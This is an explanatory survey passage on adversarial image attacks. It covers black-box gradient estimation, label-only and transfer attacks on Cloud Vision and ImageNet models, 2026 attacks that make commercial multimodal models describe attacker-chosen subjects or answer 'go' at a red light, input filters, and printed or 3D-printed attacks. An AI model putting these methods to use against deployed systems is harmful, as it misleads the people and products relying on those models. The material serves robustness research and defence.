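Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, starting from random points within the budget. The loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. For some pictures, they repeated the procedure from 100,000 starting points. The final losses were similar, but the altered pictures were about as far apart as random points within the budget. A picture therefore has many adversarial versions that are about equally damaging.

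From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients will rarely do much better than projected gradient descent. They acknowledged that the search might miss a few much worse pictures. A failed search therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a model is robust to changes within the budget.

Repeated steps matter most for targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five models gave to images on a flat plane through the anemone fish photograph, with one axis along the gradient. No model gave more than 21 different labels, out of 1,000, so a single straight step will usually miss the label the attacker wants. With 100 steps of a similar iterative method, the model used to make each picture always gave it the chosen label. Attackers can also change the quantity the steps optimize, for example by averaging the loss over many camera angles to make a physical object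 that fools a classifier.

### Estimating the gradient from answers

A customer of an online service cannot run backpropagation on the service's model, but can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each color value of each pixel in turn and seeing how the score changes. Ilyas and colleagues point out that for Inception-v3, which takes images 299 pixels square, one gradient needs 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 calls, a single step of the attack would cost about $800.

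Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies instead, a method that changes all the values together. It adds a random pattern to the picture, reads the score, and repeats this with other patterns. The estimate of the gradient is an average of the patterns, each multiplied by the score it produced:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \, F(x + \sigma\delta_i)$$

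$F$ is the score for the label the attacker wants, $\delta_i$ is a pattern of random noise the same size as the picture, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $n$ is the number of noisy pictures. The patterns come in pairs of opposites. If one pattern raises the score from 0.200 to 0.203 and its opposite lowers it to 0.197, the difference of 0.006 adds a little of the first pattern to the estimate. If both give the same score, the two patterns cancel.

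The attacker then takes a step of projected gradient descent with the estimated gradient and repeats the process. The team used 50 noisy pictures, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. Each estimate is very crude because it tests only 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. A standard calculation gives a cosine of about 0.01 between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. But every estimate has a small component in the right direction, while the errors differ from one estimate to the next and largely cancel over many steps.

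Against Inception-v3, with ε = 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255), the median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates. The value-by-value method needs about 46 times as many queries for a single gradient.

IEEE Spectrum reported that the approach could be up to 1,000 times as fast as other ways of attacking a closed system. According to the paper, the approach needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. The exact factor is uncertain because the paper includes no direct comparison with the main earlier method, which measured the size of a change differently.

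### Starting from the wrong picture

The method above needs a score for the label that the attacker wants. When Ilyas and colleagues sent Cloud Vision the photograph of skiers, it returned no score for "dog", so they started from a photograph of a dog instead.

From such a starting picture, which already has the target label, two operations alternate:

1. The attacker moves the picture closer to the original by tightening the limit on how far any value may differ from it, but only as far as the target label stays on the list.
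2. The attacker estimates the gradient from queries and uses it to raise the target label's score, which makes room for the next move towards the original.

In the tests on Inception-v3, the limit began at 0.5, half the scale, and the program tried to reduce it by 0.001 at a time. If no step kept the target label on the list, the program loosened the limit again and continued with smaller reductions. The attack was complete when the limit reached 0.05 and the target label was first on the list.

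The team tested the hardest version, in which the service returns only the top label and its score, so the target label had to rank first throughout. The attack succeeded for 93.6% of the pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries.

If the service returns labels without scores, the attacker needs a substitute for the scores. Ilyas and colleagues added slight random noise to a picture 50 times and measured how well the target label kept its place among the returned labels. A picture that keeps the label in nearly all the noisy copies is probably deep inside the region for that label, and one that keeps it in half of them is close to the edge. Each of the 50 pictures in a gradient estimate needs 50 noisy copies, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries.

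| What the attacker can see | Pictures tested | Success | Median queries | Cost at $1.50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

The costs are only illustrative, since anyone can run Inception-v3 at home. They show that hiding all the scores makes this attack far more expensive, while hiding all but the top one has a much smaller effect.

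Later work greatly reduced the number of queries needed in the label-only case. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) improved an existing method, the Boundary Attack, which also starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping the target label throughout. Within 15,000 queries, the unimproved Boundary Attack succeeded for 33% of 1,000 pictures on Inception-v3, and Ilyas and colleagues' label-only method succeeded for none.

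Brunner and colleagues made the random steps more efficient by using smooth, cloudy noise instead of independent values for each pixel, and by concentrating the changes where the two pictures still differed most. Together, these techniques raised the success rate to 80%. Also using another model's gradient to guide the steps raised it to 85%, with a median of 5,432 queries.

That is about 500 times fewer than 2.7 million, but the tests differed. Brunner and colleagues limited only the total change to the picture, so individual values could change by more than 0.05.

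### Using another model's gradient

An attacker can avoid most or all of these queries by making the adversarial image on a surrogate model and then sending it to the target. This works only if the image transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a surrogate without a copy of the target model or its training data. They collected a small set of pictures, such as ten of each handwritten digit, labeled them with the target, and trained their own network on the labeled pictures. Next they added a copy of each picture, altered in the direction that changed their network's output fastest, labeled the new pictures with the target, and trained again. The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Pictures of random noise did not work as training data, probably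 because they are too unlike real inputs.

A model hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images made using the surrogate. With simpler surrogates, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted on Google's Prediction API, not Cloud Vision. The experiment showed that an attacker can build a surrogate from labels alone, but only for small tasks.

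The attacker needs queries to build such a surrogate, but not to attack each further picture with it. If public models are similar enough to the target, the attacker needs no queries. Liu and colleagues tested this with five public ImageNet models and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They made untargeted images on one model and tried them on the other four, which labelled only 5% to 39% correctly. When they tried targeted images, the other models gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time.

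Images fooled an unseen model more often when Liu and colleagues made each one fool four models at once and tried it on a fifth. The fifth model labelled no more than 6% of the untargeted images correctly. It gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the targeted ones, depending on which model was held out. A change that exploits a weakness found only in one surrogate doesn't work on other models. In the plane through the anemone fish photograph, for example, one model had a small pocket of wrong labels, surrounded by correct ones, that the other four lacked. A change that fools four models is more likely to rely on a weakness they share with the fifth.

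These changes were larger than most of those described so far. The typical change to a value was about 23 steps out of 255 for images made on one model, about 17 for the untargeted images made on four, and about 30 for the targeted ones. Images with typical changes of less than 2 steps fooled the model they were made on but did not transfer well.

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, whose model they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. Clarifai gave unrelated labels to 76% of the targeted images made using four models, and labels close to the target to 18%. For images made using only one model, these figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged by eye which labels counted as unrelated or close, so the percentages are approximate.

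Transfer also works well combined with queries. In their attack on Cloud Vision, Cai and colleagues adjusted the weights of 20 surrogates. They first sent the target an image made with equal weights. If it failed, they sent two more, one made with a single surrogate's weight raised and the other with it lowered, and kept the better one. They therefore searched over at most 20 weights, instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. On open ImageNet classifiers, this method produced the chosen wrong label for over 90% of pictures, with about three queries each.

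### Why the same image fools different models

In the linear example, an attacker needs only rough knowledge of the target's weights. Suppose a second classifier also has weights of 0.01 and −0.01, and 60% of them have the same sign as in the first. When the attacker moves every value by one step in the direction that raises the first classifier's score, 60% of the moves raise the second classifier's score and 40% lower it. The net shift is a fifth of 5.9, or about 1.2, which is still 78 times the typical shift from random signs. Even if only 51% of the signs agree, the shift is about eight times the random one.

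Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that a change only has to point in roughly the right direction and go far enough. They also argued that networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so changes in similar directions fool them. As evidence, they made adversarial digits using a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third, much less linear model agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time.

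Liu and colleagues tested larger models, trained on ImageNet, and found that their gradients were almost at right angles to one another. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The linear example suggests that the two findings may be compatible. Agreement on 51% of signs corresponds to a cosine of only 0.02, which is almost a right angle, yet it would still shift the score by about 2.7 with changes of 23 steps, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues also found that the boundaries between correct and incorrect labels lay in similar places for all five models, which would help an image transfer even where the gradients differ.

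*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the weaknesses that separately trained models share to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not notice. Any network trained to be accurate is likely to learn many of the same patterns, so an attacker who alters them will affect every network that has learned them.

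Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that manipulated images exploit interference between the concepts a network represents. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it cannot keep them all at right angles. Strengthening one concept therefore slightly strengthens or weakens others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects to change the label. If two networks arrange their concepts in the same way, the same combination works on both.

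They tested this on artificial data with seven classes, using tiny networks with only two internal dimensions. When the inputs varied independently, each network arrived at its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When some inputs tended to occur in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. When all the inputs followed a common cycle, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

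This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers controlled the cause and saw transfer change with it, but it comes from toy networks. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues confirmed that attacks follow the predicted pattern of side effects, most clearly when they had restricted the network's last layers to a few dimensions. They present crowding as one sufficient cause of adversarial images, not the only one.

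Transfer varies greatly between pairs of models, as it should if it depends on what the two models share. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports a range of a few per cent to almost 100%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of programs that recognise AI-manipulated images, found that transfer depended mainly on how the two detectors were related. For one attack the most important factor was a shared network design, and for another it was shared training data and pretraining, the general training a model gets before its specific task.

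The best surrogates may be models trained to resist attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels, makes a model rely more on the object itself and less on texture or background. Changes computed on such a model therefore damage features that many other models also use. Goodfellow and colleagues' early results on digits are consistent with this. Images made on an adversarially trained network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while images made on the ordinary network fooled the trained one only 19.6% of the time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers of different designs become sensitive in the same parts of a picture, so even plain projected gradient descent attacks transfer well between them.

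## Are today's multimodal models still fooled?

Today's multimodal models can still be fooled. In tests from August 2026, altered pictures made Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash describe a subject of the attackers' choice in 81% of attempts. The rates for models from OpenAI and Anthropic were between 56% and 76%. The attackers had no access to these models' internals and prepared the pictures on free models. But the percentages depend heavily on how closely a description has to match the attackers' target to count as a success. Under the strictest rule in use, a similar attack succeeded in only 3% to 12% of attempts.

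In an early test, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) used open models to alter pictures, then asked Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, to describe them. Bard described 22% of them wrongly. The same approach misled Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86% of the time. These attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong description counted as a success. Most later attacks have tried to make the model describe a specific different picture, which is harder.

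### How a multimodal model reads a picture

A typical multimodal model consists mainly of an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those lists as if they were words. In PaliGemma 2, an open Google model, the encoder is called SigLIP and the language model is Gemma 2. A small conversion step turns SigLIP's output into tokens, the units a language model processes. The program puts these image tokens before the tokens of the user's question, and Gemma 2 generates an answer. Gemma 2 never receives the pixels, so it cannot check SigLIP's output against the picture.

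NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, from January 2026, demonstrates a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2. The image shows a red traffic light and the question is always "should I stop or go?", which the model correctly answers with "stop" before the attack. The attack treats the model as a classifier with one label for every token it can produce. It uses projected gradient descent to change the pixels so that the raw score of "go" rises relative to that of "stop". After 4 steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After 8 steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 steps by 13.7 to 5.6. Under the softmax, that last lead makes "go" about 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

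With the same procedure, NVIDIA got the model to answer "eject". A program that acts on the answer might have rules for "stop" and "go" but none for "eject". A classifier with only those two labels could not cause this problem. Researchers have also used altered images to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

### From open encoders to closed models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their commercial models' vision systems secret, so attackers prepare their pictures on open encoders and rely on the same pictures fooling the commercial models. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training moved each photograph's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. As a result, two photographs of dogs get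 similar numbers even if they have few pixels in common.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (multimodal large language models), Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP. One version divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It produces a list of 512 numbers for each patch and another list that summarises the whole picture.

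An attack on a classifier raises the score of a wrong label, but an encoder has no labels. The attacker therefore picks a target photograph and changes the source photograph until the encoders give both nearly the same numbers. In its simplest form, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_m \Big(1 - \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the source photograph, $\delta$ is the change to it, and $f_m$ is the summary that encoder $m$ produces. A cosine closer to 1 means the two summaries are more alike. If a closed model's encoder has learned similar associations, it will also place the altered picture near the target, and the language model will describe the target.

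The attack succeeds much less often with fewer encoders. When Yuan and colleagues used one version of CLIP instead of three, its success rate fell from 43% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 23% on Claude-Opus-4.6 and from 55% to 14% on Gemini-3-flash. Liu and colleagues had found the same effect with ImageNet classifiers in 2016.

Yuan and colleagues also filtered the gradient before each step, weakening its fine detail and keeping the broad pattern, because the finest detail tends to be specific to the encoder that produced it. Without this filter, the attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 but rose slightly on Gemini-3-flash, from 50.8% to 53.1%. The best method differs from one closed model to another, and the attacker cannot inspect the models to find out why.

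### The tests of August 2026

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the newest commercial models in these studies. They resized 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial images to 224 by 224 pixels and paired each with a random target photograph from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. No pixel value could change by more than 16/255. The five surrogates were three versions of CLIP, the small multimodal model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

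Their attack matches parts of the pictures as well as the summaries. It sorts the patches of each picture into ten groups with similar features, then uses a calculation called optimal transport to pair the groups with the smallest overall difference. Groups with no good counterpart can stay largely unmatched. Matching patches by position would make little sense, because a dog on the left of the target may have nothing like it on the left of the source.

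At each of 300 steps, the program also averages the gradient over five copies of the picture. Their brightness ranges from a quarter of the original to four times the original, and their colour balance varies at random. The change therefore has to work under many lighting conditions, so it depends less on how one encoder handles light. In a trial on six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate fell to 67.5% without the varied copies and to 69.2% without group matching.

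To measure success, Jia and colleagues asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target photograph in no more than 25 words each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

The table compares their attack with M-Attack (2025) and MPCAttack (2026). All rates come from the same 1,000 pairs, and the last five models are from August 2026.

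| Model | M-Attack | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | – | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | – | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | – | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | – | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | – | 25.0% | 55.7% |

Unlike the tests of Cloud Vision, these figures can be compared over time, because the pairs, the attack and the rule stayed the same. The attack's success rate fell by 8 to 14 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models, and by nearly 7 points between the two Claude models. It rose by 3.6 points between the two Gemini models, but with 1,000 pairs, chance could produce a change of about that size.

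Some of the decline on the GPT and Claude models may reflect tuning, since Jia and colleagues chose their settings using the earlier models. Tuning can't fully explain the decline on GPT-5.6, because MPCAttack also lost 14 to 20 points on that model. OpenAI's newer models seem harder to fool.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested another attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* and also found mixed results. It succeeded on 92.5% of pairs against GPT-4o but only 60.8% against GPT-5.4. On Google's models the rate fell from 81.3% for Gemini-2.5 to 70.2% for Gemini-3.1, while on Anthropic's it rose from 69.2% for Claude-4.6 to 76.5% for Claude-4.7. They conclude that updating a model does not necessarily make it more robust.

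The attacks have improved faster than the models. Across the six commercial models in Jia and colleagues' main test, M-Attack averaged 34.8% and their own attack averaged 75.0%, with the same budget and surrogates. A model that looked fairly safe against the methods of 2025 was therefore vulnerable to those of 2026. The attack is also quick to run, taking Wang and colleagues about 109 seconds per picture on data-centre graphics processors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since August, which the table does not cover.

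### How similar is similar enough?

A classifier's label either matches the target or does not. A description can match it partly, so someone has to decide where success begins. GPT-4o's instructions in these studies divide the scale roughly as follows:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nearly identical in meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some details differ |
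| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but a different perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme only |
| 0.0–0.2 | Unrelated |

Suppose the target photograph shows a man in a red jacket riding a brown horse along a beach. On this scale, "a man in a red coat rides a horse by the sea" should get about 0.9. "A brown horse standing in a field" should get a little over 0.5, since the horse is right but the rider and the beach are missing. "Cows grazing near the coast" might get 0.3 or 0.4.

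Yuan and colleagues published results for four thresholds, using 1,000 pairs and a budget of 16/255. They count only ratings above the threshold, which is slightly stricter than the rule Jia and colleagues used.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
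| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

The same answers from Gemini-3-flash therefore give the attack a success rate of 84% at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. These rates are consistent because the attack often changes the subject of the description but rarely reproduces the details of the target.

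Yuan and colleagues found a similar result with a check that doesn't use similarity ratings. They took up to three nouns from the description of each target and looked for them in the description of the altered picture. On Gemini-3-flash, at least one noun appeared in 83% of 100 cases, but all of them appeared in only 21%.

Comparing success rates between papers can be badly misleading if the papers use different thresholds. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report the highest headline figure of these studies, a success rate of up to 97%, using a threshold of 0.3. On Gemini-3.5-Flash they report 85%, compared with 77.6% for Jia and colleagues. But at a threshold of 0.5 their rate falls to 59%, well below Jia and colleagues', and it drops to 40% at 0.7 and 29% at 0.8.

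Unlike the others, their attack is guided by a multimodal model. The program covers parts of the source picture with grey squares, one at a time, records how the model's description changes, and concentrates the attack on the parts that matter most. One version queries the model under attack 121 times per picture. Another queries the open model Qwen3-VL instead and does nearly as well, with an 81% success rate on Gemini-3.5-Flash at the 0.3 threshold.

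In one example, the source image shows a dog and the target image shows craft tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the altered image as leatherworking tools laid out on grass and did not mention a dog. It listed scissors, an awl, scraps of leather and a cutting mat.

The main reason to doubt Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results is their low figure for M-Attack, an older method. They report that it succeeded on only 9% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Yuan and colleagues got 77% with the same threshold of 0.3. Other results for M-Attack agree closely. At a threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues report 42.5% on the same Claude model and Yuan and colleagues report 42.1%. On GPT-5.4, Jia, Yuan and Wang and their colleagues report 21.9%, 23.4% and 23.0% respectively. The 9% therefore looks specific to Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's set-up, and so does the large lead over M-Attack that they claim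 on Claude.

### Which threshold is fairest?

A threshold of 0.3 is less lenient than it sounds. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three people, who did not know GPT-4o's verdicts, whether each of 300 answers matched the intended target. By majority vote, 77.7% did, compared with 79.3% when GPT-4o's ratings were used with the 0.3 threshold. The two methods agreed on 93.7% of the individual answers. Ordinary readers apparently accept many descriptions that would rate as only loosely related on the scale.

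On the other hand, a threshold of 0.3 counts some chance similarities as successes. Yuan and colleagues also ran four older attacks, including the one from the Bard study, that hardly work on today's commercial models. On the six models in the table above, these attacks scored 0% or 1% at a threshold of 0.5 but up to 9% at 0.3, presumably because two unrelated photographs sometimes share a theme, such as people outdoors.

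The attack from Dong and colleagues' Bard study scored 0% on all six models at 0.5, compared with 22% on Bard itself in 2023. This does not show that Google's models have become immune to it, because Dong's team counted every wrong description as a success, while Yuan and colleagues counted only descriptions of the target.

A threshold of 0.9 is stricter than most attackers would need. Someone who wants a model to mistake a panda for a dog does not care about the breed or the background. The 0.5 threshold comes closest to measuring whether the model named the attacker's subject, and many successes score well above it. On Gemini-3.7-Flash, Jia and colleagues' average rating over all pairs was 0.647, with 81.2% successes. Since every failure scored between 0 and 0.5, the successes must have averaged between 0.68 and 0.80, around the band for "core meaning aligned".

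Even so, a success under this rule does not prove that the model overlooked the real subject. GPT-4o is instructed to penalize extra information only lightly if it does not contradict the target, so "a dog sitting next to a panda" could pass as a description of a dog. The rule can also miss wrong answers. If the target was a dog and the model describes a panda as a raccoon, the attack counts as a failure, although an untargeted test would count it as a success.

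One odd result suggests that the ratings need a control. On Gemma-3-27B-it, an open Google model, the four older attacks scored between 54% and 68% at the 0.3 threshold. At 0.9 they still scored between 4% and 10%, compared with almost nothing on any other model. Gemma is more likely to have given similar answers to many different pictures than to be the only model on which these weak attacks worked. A control with unaltered source photographs would show how often it gives such similar answers.

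### Does it help if the model reasons first?

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the attack worked about as often when models wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering, as many current models can. Such reasoning might have helped a model notice that parts of the picture did not fit together. At the 0.5 threshold, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of pairs against the standard GPT-5.4 and 46.1% against the reasoning version. The rates were 76.8% and 74.0% for Claude-Opus-4.6, and 50.8% and 51.0% for Gemini-3-flash. With 1,000 pairs, differences this small could all be due to chance.

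Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where success at the 0.3 threshold fell from 64% to 60% with extended thinking. With 100 pairs, that difference could also be due to chance.

OpenAI's research is more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many kinds of attack succeeded less often when OpenAI's reasoning models used more computation on each answer, although there were important exceptions. Their tests included adversarial images from the Bard study.

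The two findings are compatible. The images from the Bard study were several model generations old and were designed only to cause a mistake. Such images may retain enough information about the real object for a model that reasons longer to identify it. The 2026 attacks instead push the encoder's output towards a specific, coherent scene. Yuan and colleagues think the damage happens before reasoning starts, so further reasoning only builds on false evidence. Their results fit that explanation, though they did not test it by examining a reasoning model's internals.

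### Smaller changes and input filters

Success depends strongly on the perturbation budget. Yuan and colleagues tried four budgets on 100 pairs and averaged the results for GPT-5.4, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Gemini-3-flash:

| Budget | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The main results all come from attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255. In the three examples that Jia and colleagues measured, the typical change is about 7 steps. The subject stays obvious, but a careful viewer could notice something wrong with the picture. Attacks that make only tiny changes still mostly fail against multimodal models.

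A company could also filter every picture before its model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on six commercial models, with 100 pairs for each model:

| Filter | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (16 per channel) | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a trained compression network | 61.8% |
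| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained restoration network | 58.7% |

JPEG compression, which many pictures go through anyway, barely helps. The median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This simple operation does almost as well as the two trained networks, but the attack still succeeds more than half the time.

Blurring was far more effective against Yuan and colleagues' attack. A light Gaussian blur cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 29% on Claude-Opus-4.6, from 55% to 22% on Gemini-3-flash and from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest did not help, and on GPT-5.4 it raised the success rate from 43% to 59%. This may be because the attack uses random crops while it prepares the picture.

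Like the 2017 test of a noise filter on Cloud Vision, these tests include no attacks designed to survive the filter and do not measure its effect on ordinary pictures. An attacker who expected a blur could account for it when calculating how to alter the image, just as Jia and colleagues accounted for changes in brightness.

The filter results are better for comparing filters than for estimating how often attacks succeed. The undefended success rate of 85.5% comes from only 100 pairs, and the same attack on the same six models averaged 75.0% over the full 1,000. MPCAttack and a newer version of M-Attack also scored about 10 points higher on the smaller set, so those 100 pairs were probably easier.

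## Do such attacks work, and do they matter, outside the laboratory?

Altered images can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout, and an MIT group made a plastic turtle that an open Google model labelled a rifle from most angles. Attacks on commercial products have a much weaker record. In the broadest test on cars, the attack failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack and vehicle. People evade automatic filters for profit, but they seem to use crude tricks such as cropping a video, not the computed changes that most of the research is about.

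### Through a printer and a camera

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel, but one who wants to fool a camera does not, because the printer, the lighting and the camera all change the picture before it reaches the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how much of an attack survives these changes. With full access to Inception-v3, they altered ImageNet photographs, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out each picture and ran it through the same model. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointed it roughly straight at the page, and did nothing to help the alterations survive.

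The table shows how often the model's top label was correct under two of the attacks tested. One is the fast gradient sign method. The other changes the picture in many small steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Each row is based on about 100 randomly chosen photographs.

| Attack | Budget | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, original file | Altered, photographed |
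|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2/255 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% |
| Least likely label | 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely label | 2/255 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% |

The least-likely-label attack fooled the model more often than the fast method when the model read the image files directly, but much less often when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with a "destruction rate", the share of pictures labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it that were labelled correctly again once printed and photographed. At 16/255, the rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the least-likely-label attack. They suggest that the latter's many small steps produce a subtler pattern that a camera disturbs more easily because it depends on exact pixel values. In separate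 tests on the computer, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more of the attacks than changes in brightness or contrast did.

An attacker can also choose which pictures to print. When the team kept only altered pictures that the model had misclassified with high confidence, the model correctly classified 5.1% of the photographed pictures made with the fast method at 16/255. For the least-likely-label attack, it classified 87.5% correctly, so a confident wrong answer on the digital picture did not reliably predict that the attack would work after printing.

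The team also showed printed images to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app's labels changed. They reported no success rate for this demonstration.

### The objection from viewpoint

Attacks are easier when the camera points straight at a flat page. Two other teams found that standard adversarial images often lose their effect when the viewpoint changes, and one of them titled its 2017 paper *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*. If a car sees a sign from many distances and angles, a change that works in only one view hardly matters.

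Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, took this objection seriously and answered it with a method called expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the altered picture that gets the highest probability for the chosen label. Their method looks for the one that gets the highest average over many views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

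Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over viewing conditions $t$, such as rotation, distance and lighting, drawn at random from a collection $T$. The second term penalises visible change, measured as colour difference in LAB, a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equal to people. The weight of this penalty is $\lambda$.

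Suppose a dark stripe on a turtle's shell raises the log-probability of "rifle" by 3 when seen from the front but lowers it by 4 from the side, while a pale spot raises it by 1 in both views. An attack optimized only for the front view would use the stripe. Expectation over transformation optimizes the average across views, so it would use the spot, which raises the log-probability by 1 on average, while the stripe lowers it by 0.5.

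The attacker's program cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a fresh sample of views, averages their gradients and takes a step of projected gradient descent. For a solid object, $x$ is its coloured surface, or texture, and $t$ includes drawing the object from some angle. In a simple drawing program, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of pixels in the texture, plus a constant, so the attacker's program can trace the gradient back from the screen to the texture.

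Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for solid objects and reused up to 80% of them in the next step to save time. For objects they meant to print, they allowed for any rotation, light from half to twice the normal strength, camera noise and the colour errors of 3D printers.

### The turtle and the baseball

The method worked well in simulation. Athalye and colleagues chose a random wrong label for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altered the photograph to make the model give that label, and tested it under 1,000 random changes of scale, angle, brightness, noise and position. On average, the model gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time and a correct one 0.9% of the time. For 200 simulated solid objects, it gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views, but the results varied a lot between objects.

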